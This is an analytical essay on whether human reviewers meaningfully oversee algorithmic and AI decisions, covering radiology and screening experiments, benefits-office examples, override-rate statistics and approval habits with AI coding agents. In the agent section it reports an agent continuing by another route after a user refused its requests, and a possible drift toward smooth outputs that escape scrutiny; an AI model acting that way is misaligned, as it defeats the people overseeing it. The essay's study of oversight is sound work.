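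Automation neglect, or giving the AI too little weight, wastes good advice but can't make decisions worse by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Double counting evidence that the radiologist and the AI share can make decisions worse. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI's estimate rests only on the same shadow, so it should not change the radiologist's. But if the radiologist treats it as new evidence that is three times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, the odds rise to 6 to 3, or 67%. Even a radiologist who gives the AI half that weight (*b* = 0.5) ends up at 54%. If they recommend treatment above 50%, they will now recommend it even though the AI added no new evidence.

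The radiologists looked at the evidence and gave the AI's output too little weight overall, yet it still led some of them to make mistakes. Telling them to trust the AI more, or less, would not have fixed this, because they needed to know when its output added information they didn't already have.

### Assigning cases to the person or the machine

Agarwal and colleagues propose instead using the AI's own estimate to decide whether each case goes to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who can see the estimate. Each case would go to whichever option had the lowest combined burden of expected errors and radiologists' time. If radiologists were ideal reasoners, none should work without the estimate, since seeing it would add no burden and could only help. But given the mistakes real radiologists made, the researchers calculated that most cases should go to the AI alone or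 to a radiologist who can't see its estimate.

This result is awkward for supporters of output-first review because, judged by accuracy, their own standard, it favours blind review for many of the cases that people still handle. Their best reply is that the mistakes may be correctable. Agarwal and colleagues found that many more cases should go to AI-assisted radiologists if the radiologists combined the evidence properly. The participants had seen only fifty worked examples of the AI's output before they started, far fewer than a radiologist who uses such a tool every day would see. The algorithm also dates from 2019, and a stronger one would change the division of cases, probably in favour of the AI alone.

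MASAI may have benefited from assignment too. Its AI never cleared a mammogram without a human reader, but its score directed the second readers to the riskier images. Some of the trial's success could therefore have come from using radiologists' time better, even if the marks on the images helped them very little.

If a benefits office let the software decide some cases alone, these would include refusals that no person had considered, which data-protection law treats as solely automated decisions. The office could instead have a caseworker review every refusal and still use the software's confidence to decide how much time to spend on each file.

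### When the recommendation comes with reasons

Some also hope that explanations will help reviewers tell good outputs from bad ones. A caseworker who sees why the software flagged a claim might notice that it counted back pay as regular income. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested this with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures. They recruited 72 experts and 156 other screeners to decide which of 48 entries to a health competition should advance to the next round. The screeners made some decisions without AI. For others, they saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, either on its own or with a written rationale.

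Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they saw either kind of recommendation. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, which screeners could check. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

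Following the AI more often would improve decisions if the AI was right, so the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. A conference version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that both forms of AI improved screeners' decisions, but that adding rationales didn't improve them further. But according to the abstract of the latest version, in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar* for a talk in November 2026, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The rationales mainly made screeners follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more entries that the experts would have passed.

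The recommendation alone helped, which supports showing the output. But the rationales did not help people see when the output was wrong, which matters most here. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person rejects a mistaken recommendation. A language model can write a fluent rationale for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one, and the rationale need not reflect how the model arrived at the recommendation. However, the expert panel's verdicts on subjective criteria are themselves opinions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements about promising ideas.

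Explanations can also prompt unhelpful overrides. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which participants read short biographies while an AI predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 points more often when its explanation highlighted gendered words rather than job-related ones, but these overrides were no more accurate.

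An explanation may be more useful if it makes the recommendation easy to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports research suggesting that people accept fewer wrong recommendations when engaging with the explanation takes less effort or benefits them more. Suppose a benefits caseworker reads that a claimant declared £900 but the payslip on page 3 shows £2,400. The caseworker can check this in seconds by turning to that page, where the words "back pay" also appear. A paragraph arguing that the claimant is probably ineligible would give the caseworker nothing to look up.

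### When nobody learns the right answer

Appropriate reliance is defined by whether the output was right, so measuring it requires a correct answer to compare the output with. The MASAI researchers could wait two years for missed cancers to appear. The other two teams assembled expert panels. Most offices do neither, and their records mainly show how often staff agreed with the software.

Agreement is hard to interpret even in a very large dataset. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring,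 but it is too crude a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

Measuring how well caseworkers review claims is harder in a benefits office, because the decision itself affects which mistakes come to light. The office learns of a wrongful refusal if the claimant appeals, but many won't, and their refusals stay in the records as correct decisions. Wrong payments surface only if someone audits them. Economists call this the selective labels problem. An office that scored its caseworkers on known errors would be using an unrepresentative set of claims.

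The office could copy Agarwal and colleagues and have a panel decide a random sample of claims again. The panel would have to work without seeing the flag, or the flag would influence the panel's answers as well as the reviewers' decisions. Even an office that rejects blind review for everyday work therefore needs it here. This method also takes a lot of expert time. If the software is right on 95% of claims, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 wrong outputs, and five experts spending 15 minutes each on every claim would need 1,250 hours in total. Planting errors takes less time, because the office already knows the right answer to a claim it has altered.

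The measurement also goes out of date. Suppose an update cuts the software's accuracy from 95% to 85% while the caseworker's stays at 90%. The software is now right in only 39% of their disagreements, so deferring to it, which used to improve the caseworker's accuracy, now reduces it. Disagreements would also rise from 14% of claims to 22%, which would alert a manager to the change, but only if some caseworkers still record their judgments before they see the flag.

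## The case that case-by-case human review cannot be the safeguard

Decide-first and output-first review both assume that a well-run office can get caseworkers to catch the software's mistakes one claim at a time. Ben Green (2022) of the University of Michigan makes the fullest case against this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argues that people cannot do the job oversight rules give them, and that the rules therefore do harm by making flawed tools look safe and leaving frontline staff to take the blame.

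### What the rules ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on the part people should play when governments use algorithms, and sorted them by their main requirement:

| Requirement | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies |
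| Make human involvement "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern American risk-scoring tools that Green included because they were controversial.

An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "confirm", so the restriction may encourage rubber-stamping. Many laws with such restrictions also let people request a human review after an automated decision. But people have to know they can ask, and a claimant may miss a rent payment before anyone answers.

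Rules that preserve discretion assume that staff will use it well. Green cites research on police in London, who judged live facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from algorithms, mostly by detaining defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Green counts this as harmful, but it is harder to say whether each decision was a mistake, because judges must consider more than the risk the algorithm predicts.

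No rule that asks for "meaningful" involvement defines it precisely. Green finds three conditions in these rules: reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's output. Many reviewers already have the authority to overrule. Explanations often fail to improve their understanding, as with the written rationales in the MIT Solve experiment. Considering all the relevant information is difficult because an algorithm can change what people pay attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

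Green also sees a contradiction in the reviewers' job. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

### Letting people adjust a prediction

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested how people use the power to change an algorithm's answer. They asked 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants saw 20 profiles, each with nine facts such as the student's favourite subject and family background. Before every fifth profile, they chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were equally accurate on average, and kept the two predictions for each student almost identical.

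For 108 participants, the prediction they received became their final answer. The other 184 could change the prediction, but the researchers sometimes gave them one from the source they had not chosen. All participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but they did not learn the right answers during the experiment.

| | Had to accept the prediction | Could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over a person | 66% | 73% |
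| Confidence in their answers, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentile ranks | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Participants who could change the predictions changed 63% of them, but were no more likely to change the least accurate ones. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter and 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes to the least accurate predictions.

The loss of accuracy was small, at 0.6 of a percentile rank. Participants also had little chance of spotting the worst predictions, because they saw only the nine facts that the model had used. If a student did far better than those facts suggested, nothing in the profile would have shown it. A caseworker who can read an employer's letter is better able to spot a bad prediction. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to second-guess a model when they have no information beyond the model's inputs, but weak evidence against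 review in general.

The results for choice and confidence support Green's argument more strongly. Being able to make changes made people keener on the model and more confident in their answers, even though those answers were slightly worse.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Green argues that courts and agencies are also falsely reassured by human review. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the score's accuracy and bias, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no point in using one that never does.

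Except in blind review, this objection seems to apply to any independent reviewer, who by definition would reach the same judgment whatever the software's output. In blind review, a senior caseworker settles disagreements between the software and the first caseworker, so the software changes some final decisions without influencing the first caseworker. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the same judge saw the score and set the sentence.

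Human review also gives an agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man based on an incorrect facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

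*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft by raising its nose. American news coverage focused on their errors. But Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. The stall warning also misled the crew, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected its readings, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

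Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Newsday reports that federal investigators also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

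The operators in these cases made mistakes, and Elish does not claim otherwise. Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and the manufacturer took the blame. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when they could, in theory, have stepped in, and a rule requiring human review puts caseworkers in that position. Elish chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often blame falls unfairly.

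### Approving the tool before anyone uses it

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, under which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. Green does not want governments to ban all algorithms or to let them decide everything alone.

The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would prohibit some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the software or careful the reviewer. Catching every false match would not answer the objection that the police should not be using the technology. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

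| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, perhaps with some help from the algorithm | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, perhaps with some help from the algorithm |

When people use an algorithm to help them make decisions, the agency needs rigorous evidence that it improves those decisions. If the agency proposes human oversight, it must also show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the algorithm is in use. Until the agency has this evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight does not work.

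The agency then publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether to approve the algorithm. Green models this process on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology, after discussion at a public meeting.

A benefits office would have to show that its caseworkers make better decisions with the flag than without it. Supporters of output-first review want the same kind of measurement, but here the office would have to complete it before any claimant received a flagged refusal, and could not use the software if the results were poor.

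Tests before launch have limits, though. An afternoon's experiment can't show how caseworkers will treat the flag after two years and thousands of claims, which is one reason Green also asks for monitoring. A council might approve a poor tool because it saves money. Even a good tool makes mistakes, and someone needs to find them for the claimants affected.

### Medical AI without a doctor checking each answer

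Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, makes a similar argument about health care. Doctors often lack the time and training to check an algorithm's answers, and many places have no suitable doctor. Price told Michigan Law that a tool meant to do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check it.

Doctors who do check also have reasons to agree with the tool. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient could get needless treatment, but overruling it means extra paperwork and possible liability for the doctor.

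Price wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Experts would check random samples of its work after release. Until tools tested this way exist, hospitals should tell doctors exactly what their role is, because checking a diagnosis is a different job from explaining it kindly to a patient.

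Spot checks protect patients or claimants as a group better than they protect any one person. Suppose a benefits office uses software that decides 1,000 claims a week with 95% accuracy, and auditors who are always right check 5% of them. They will find two or three of the week's 50 errors. Over four weeks, they will find about 10 errors in the 200 claims they check. If an update cuts the software's accuracy to 85%, they will find about 30, which should alert the office. A caseworker who sees only their own claims could easily miss the change.

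One of Price's examples shows why medical AI would be hard to test centrally. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings. Each hospital would need to test such a tool on its own patients, but many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to do so. These hospitals often have the fewest specialists, so a tool that needs no doctor would help them most.

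### When reviewing erodes the reviewer's skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little direction, and may ask a person to approve some of the steps. People who face a stream of these requests stop reading them closely. They also get less practice at the task, so they become worse at noticing when the agent has done it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over as the machine does more.

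Suppose that years of approving flags in the invented benefits office reduce the caseworker's unaided accuracy from 90% to 80%, while the software's stays at 95%. In every 1,000 claims, the number that only the caseworker would get right falls from 45 to 40, while the number that only the software would get right doubles from 95 to 190. The software is now right in 83% of disagreements, up from 68%, so the caseworker is more likely to be wrong when they trust their own judgment over the software's.

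Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on users' approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

The paper only reviews existing research. Some of its evidence comes from programmers' accounts of their own boredom and from a study of brain activity during essay writing. It gives good reason to expect reviewers' skills to decline, but doesn't measure how fast this would happen to a caseworker who still reads files.

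Mitchell and colleagues still want human oversight. They argue that testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to supervise it while it runs. This is a reason not to rely mainly on prior approval, at least for agents. They would have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly do the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. They would also plant errors to test reviewers' attention and remove targets that reward speed.

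### What reviewers know and what claimants are owed

Defenders of case-by-case review reply that reviewers often have information that the algorithm lacks. Green acknowledges one case in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, but argues that an agency should fix or stop using an algorithm that ignores something essential. A benefits office could fix its software to recognise back pay, which is common enough, but not hardship that nobody foresaw. How often reviewers have such information, and whether they use it well, are empirical questions.

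Defenders also argue that failure under bad conditions does not show that review would fail under good ones. Poland's employment advisers were overworked, and Robodebt's managers rewarded volume. Software design can also discourage independent judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without recording a judgment of their own. The researchers suspect that this encourages agreement.

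This reply also depends on evidence, and Green agrees that nobody yet knows how good human oversight could become. Green mentions experiments in which people did better after making a preliminary decision. But some obvious remedies have failed, such as Skitka's instruction to verify every prompt, and good conditions cost money. Someone has to decide whether an agency may use the algorithm before the evidence is complete. Green would make the agency wait, which is a judgment about who should bear the risk.

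The claim that people deserve to be heard by another person is about rights. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision raises ethical questions or depends on context, and Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Accuracy figures can't settle this disagreement. A claimant could reasonably want a person to hear them before their income stops, even if the software alone would make fewer mistakes.

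Rubber-stamping does not satisfy that claim, because a caseworker who never opens the employer's letter has not heard the claimant. The office can test whether caseworkers consider what claimants tell them. But hearing claimants need not be part of checking the software. The office could interview every claimant before refusing a claim and still rely on testing and audits to find the software's errors.

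## What override rates and review times can and cannot show

An office with an electronic case system already has records of how often its reviewers change the algorithm's output and how long they take. Critics of human review often treat near-total agreement with an algorithm as proof of rubber-stamping, but an agency can reply that good software should rarely need correcting. The figures usually cited come from prisons in Catalonia, job centres in Poland and an American health insurer.

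### Prisoners, jobseekers and insurance claims

Staff in Catalan prisons interview each inmate about every six months and record up to 43 risk factors. The RisCanvi tool uses a statistical formula to convert these into a rating of low, medium or high risk, which about 100 staff known as validators then confirm or change. Jordi Camps, a Catalan official, said in an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

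Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the validators' colleagues supplied the answers on which the rating is based. But Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist in Barcelona who has studied the tool, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. Experts who are harsher when they judge alone should disagree with the tool fairly often, so a 95% match suggests that its rating influences the validators. Measuring that influence would require knowing how often they would reach the same rating without seeing the tool's.

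The agreement rate also leaves out prisoners who had no rating to review. Ara's *80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Employers' figures have a similar gap if recruiters open only the high-scoring applications, and the UK's data-protection regulator has raised the concern that low-scoring applicants may not be reviewed.

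In Poland, job-centre staff interviewed jobseekers using a computer form. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, the software scored each entry from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign the jobseeker to one of three categories. Commentators usually say that staff changed fewer than 1% of these categories. This low rate does not necessarily mean that staff trusted the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

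HIIG, a Berlin research institute, explains that Polish staff who had a low opinion of the tool still left its results unchanged, partly because the rules made a jobseeker's category difficult to change. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the same system, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how caseworkers oversee an algorithm. The Polish override rate therefore can't show whether staff had failed to assess the jobseeker or had assessed the case and given up on changing the result.

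An override rate can miss disagreement altogether. The Polish form offered 22 answers to a question about the jobseeker's main obstacle to finding work. Staff who disagreed with the resulting category could in principle go back and change the answer, and the records would then show that they agreed with the software.

The American insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to check claims for routine tests and treatments. PxDx compares the diagnosis on each claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. Cigna pays matching claims automatically and sends mismatches to doctors on its staff, who sign off the refusals. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, reported from internal documents that these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds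 on each. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 refusals in 10 seconds.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patients' records.

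A rougher estimate does not depend on the disputed average. According to an internal scorecard, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, that would have left less than 10 seconds per claim. That may be enough time to compare a code with a list, but not to read a medical file.

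The dispute is partly about what the doctors were supposed to assess. Cigna treats the question as whether the claim meets its coverage policy, while the people suing it say a doctor had to judge whether the individual patient needed the treatment. ProPublica follows one patient, Nick van Terheyden, whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal.

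The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed a claim for benefits under the patients' health plans but allowed claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies breaking the law and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Three of the six named plaintiffs were removed from the case in 2025, and a fourth left in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

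When the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) was filed on 24 August, the California court had not decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. Both sides were still questioning witnesses. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

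### Approving what an AI agent does

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent, which writes and runs software, approve 97% of permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier quoted Anthropic's figure as 93%. Anthropic cites the 97% as evidence that manual review can become habitual, and uses this to support a mode that asks users less often. It acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too.

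The software company Hyrax reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and concludes that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, and the rejections show that users are willing to say no. But a plan contains many more choices that a user might reasonably want to change than a single request does, so the gap between the rejection rates for plans and requests doesn't measure how carefully users read either one.

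Even a careful user may lack the information to assess a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found 31 in which the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. Nobody reviewed those actions, but they raise the approval rate if the company counts automatic approvals.

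Users may also supervise an agent without rejecting anything. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for later research, that developers who watch an agent work and interrupt it when necessary look less closely at its approval requests. If so, their approval rate would make them seem less careful than they are. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent found another way to continue.

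### How much of the agreement is copying?

One calculation is possible for the invented benefits office but not for these real cases. A caseworker who judges the office's claims blind disagrees with the software on 14% of them, so blind agreement is 86%. Suppose the office's records show 99% agreement when caseworkers can see the flag.

The simplest explanation is a mixture. On a share *c* of claims the caseworker copies the output, and on the rest they judge as if they had never seen it. If *A* is the observed agreement and *B* the blind agreement, then

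$$A = c + (1-c)\,B \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{A-B}{1-B} = \frac{0.99-0.86}{1-0.86} \approx 93\%$$

This result depends heavily on *B*. If the caseworker gets wrong every claim the software gets wrong, both are right on 90% of claims and give the same wrong answer on 5%. Blind agreement then rises to 95%, and the copying share falls to 80%. If observed agreement were 95%, the figure Camps gave for RisCanvi, the copying share would be 64% on the first assumption and zero on the second. The office's numbers can't be carried over to prisons, but they show that an agreement rate is weak evidence of copying unless the blind agreement rate is also known.

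The model also depends on the assumption that caseworkers copy hard and easy claims equally often. Suppose half the claims are easy, and blind agreement is 100% on those and 72% on the hard half. A caseworker who judges every easy claim independently and copies 93% of the hard ones also reaches 99% agreement, but has copied only 46% of all claims. If they copied only easy claims, agreement would stay at 86% and the formula would give a copying rate of zero.

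The most important assumption is that a caseworker either copies the output or ignores it. A careful caseworker who knows that the software is usually right may read the whole file, lean towards refusing, see that the software would pay, and change their mind. Here are two caseworkers with identical override rates:

| Per 1,000 claims | Copies 93%, judges the rest alone | Reads everything, overrules only on strong evidence |
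|---|---|---|
| Files read | 71 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides that are correct | 3 | 9 |
| Agreement with the software | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 94.6% | 95.8% |

Each caseworker would have disagreed with the software on 140 claims when working blind, but disagrees on only 10 when the flag is visible. The flag has removed 93% of each caseworker's disagreements. The formula measures this influence on decisions, but it gives the same result for an inattentive caseworker as for one who has thought about the claim and deferred.

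Neither caseworker is independent, but a claimant has good reason to prefer the second. An office that doesn't know which kind it employs still has to decide what to do. The EDPS advises organisations whose operators rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to apply effective oversight accordingly. Under that advice, 99% agreement is a reason to investigate, even though it doesn't prove that anyone rubber-stamped a claim.

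### Narrowing down the explanations

The most useful addition is the blind agreement rate, which the office can estimate from blind second readings of a random sample of both flagged and unflagged claims. If 400 claims give a blind agreement rate of 86%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. With 99% observed agreement, the flag's influence is between 91% and 94%. The estimate is much less precise when reviewers override more often. With 90% observed agreement and the same sample, the range would be 6% to 43%.

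The blind readers should be as skilled as the original caseworkers, and the office should assign claims to them at random. Some of their decisions will differ from the first ones because people are inconsistent, so a single reversal doesn't show that the first caseworker copied the flag. The office can learn more by comparing the rates across the whole sample and by asking a panel which answer was right when the two decisions differ.

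A correction for chance is cheaper, though it answers a narrower question. If the software flags only 2% of claims, a caseworker who pays everyone without looking agrees with it 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. The caseworker who pays everyone has a kappa of zero. HIIG reports that in Poland 2% of jobseekers were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Two people who assigned categories at random in those proportions would agree 53% of the time, so raw agreement of 99% would give a kappa of 0.98.

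Copying also produces a high kappa, so a high kappa can rule out chance as the explanation for agreement but can't rule out the algorithm's influence on reviewers. The copying formula has the same structure but uses blind agreement in place of chance agreement, so it helps show the effect of the flag.

Comparing caseworkers' override rates can also help, provided that the office assigns claims randomly. If ten people each review 1,000 claims and typically override 10, most should fall between about 4 and 16 by chance. A caseworker who never overrides and one who overrides 40 evidently apply different standards, and the office should reread claims from both. Similar rates don't establish that caseworkers are assessing claims independently, because all ten may be copying the algorithm's decisions.

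Changes over time are harder to dismiss. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, and the typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same. Reviewers may have become less careful, or they may have learned which tasks to give an agent, so that more of the code deserved approval.

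The decline can be quick within a single session. Hyrax reports that testers in an Anthropic experiment blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Improvement in the agent can't explain the drop, because the commands were dangerous throughout.

*Habituation at the Gate* also reports that the time from request to decision rose about 3.5-fold, while reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The researchers infer that requests waited longer in the queue and received less active inspection. A manager who used this time to judge care would have thought the reviewers were becoming more thorough.

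The benefits office should therefore record how long the caseworker has the file open on screen and which documents they open. It also needs a minimum reading time, which it can set by timing competent caseworkers as they read a sample of files. If nobody can read a typical file in under five minutes, a caseworker who decides after 20 seconds hasn't read it all. But having the file open for 15 minutes doesn't show that the caseworker read it.

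Average review time can hide decisions made without real review. If the first caseworker in the table spends five seconds on each copied claim and 15 minutes on each of the others, the average is just over a minute. That could pass for quick but real review, although the caseworker read only 7% of the files. The share of decisions made in less than the minimum time would reveal the problem. It would also distinguish the two caseworkers in the table, whose override rates are identical.

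### When the figures become targets

Once caseworkers know that their figures matter, they can change the figures without changing how they review. Suppose the office decides that 10 overrides per 1,000 claims is suspiciously low and demands 50. A caseworker with no new evidence could meet the quota by reversing 40 more outputs at random. If the software is 95% accurate, about 38 of those reversals would introduce an error and about 2 would correct one. Accuracy would fall by about 3.6 percentage points, while the higher override rate would suggest more careful review. A caseworker could do less damage by reversing only borderline claims, but the extra overrides still wouldn't show whether they had read the other files.

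Reviewers can satisfy a minimum review time just as easily, by leaving a file open while doing something else. Speed targets encourage them to spend less time on each case. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that Debbie Day, a former medical director, alleges that review speed helped determine raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors' work.

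Override rates and review times are safer to use for choosing whose decisions to check. If a caseworker's override rate suddenly halves, or half their decisions take less than the minimum reading time, the office can send a random sample of that caseworker's claims for a blind second reading. The office should not use either figure to set pay or appraise staff, so that caseworkers have less reason to manipulate them.

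## Planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them

A blind second reading gives a benefits office two opinions on a claim, and someone still has to decide which is right. When the office plants an error, it knows the right answer before the caseworker opens the file, so it can measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch.

The test could work like this:

1. The office picks closed claims whose right answer is beyond dispute and removes the claimants' identifying details.
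2. It gives some of these claims a wrong output. A claim with innocent back pay gets a flag, for example, and a claim with income above the limit gets none. Other test claims keep a correct output.
3. It slips the test claims into the ordinary queue at a low rate. Caseworkers know that the office runs such tests, but not which claims are tests.
4. The system intercepts every decision on a test claim, so that no letter goes out and no payment changes.
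5. The office counts catches, where the caseworker rejects a wrong output, and false alarms, where the caseworker rejects a correct one.
6. The caseworker then learns the result and sees any evidence they missed.

The office needs to plant both wrong flags and missing flags, because reviewers can get better at catching one but not the other. In Skitka's experiment, training reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors.

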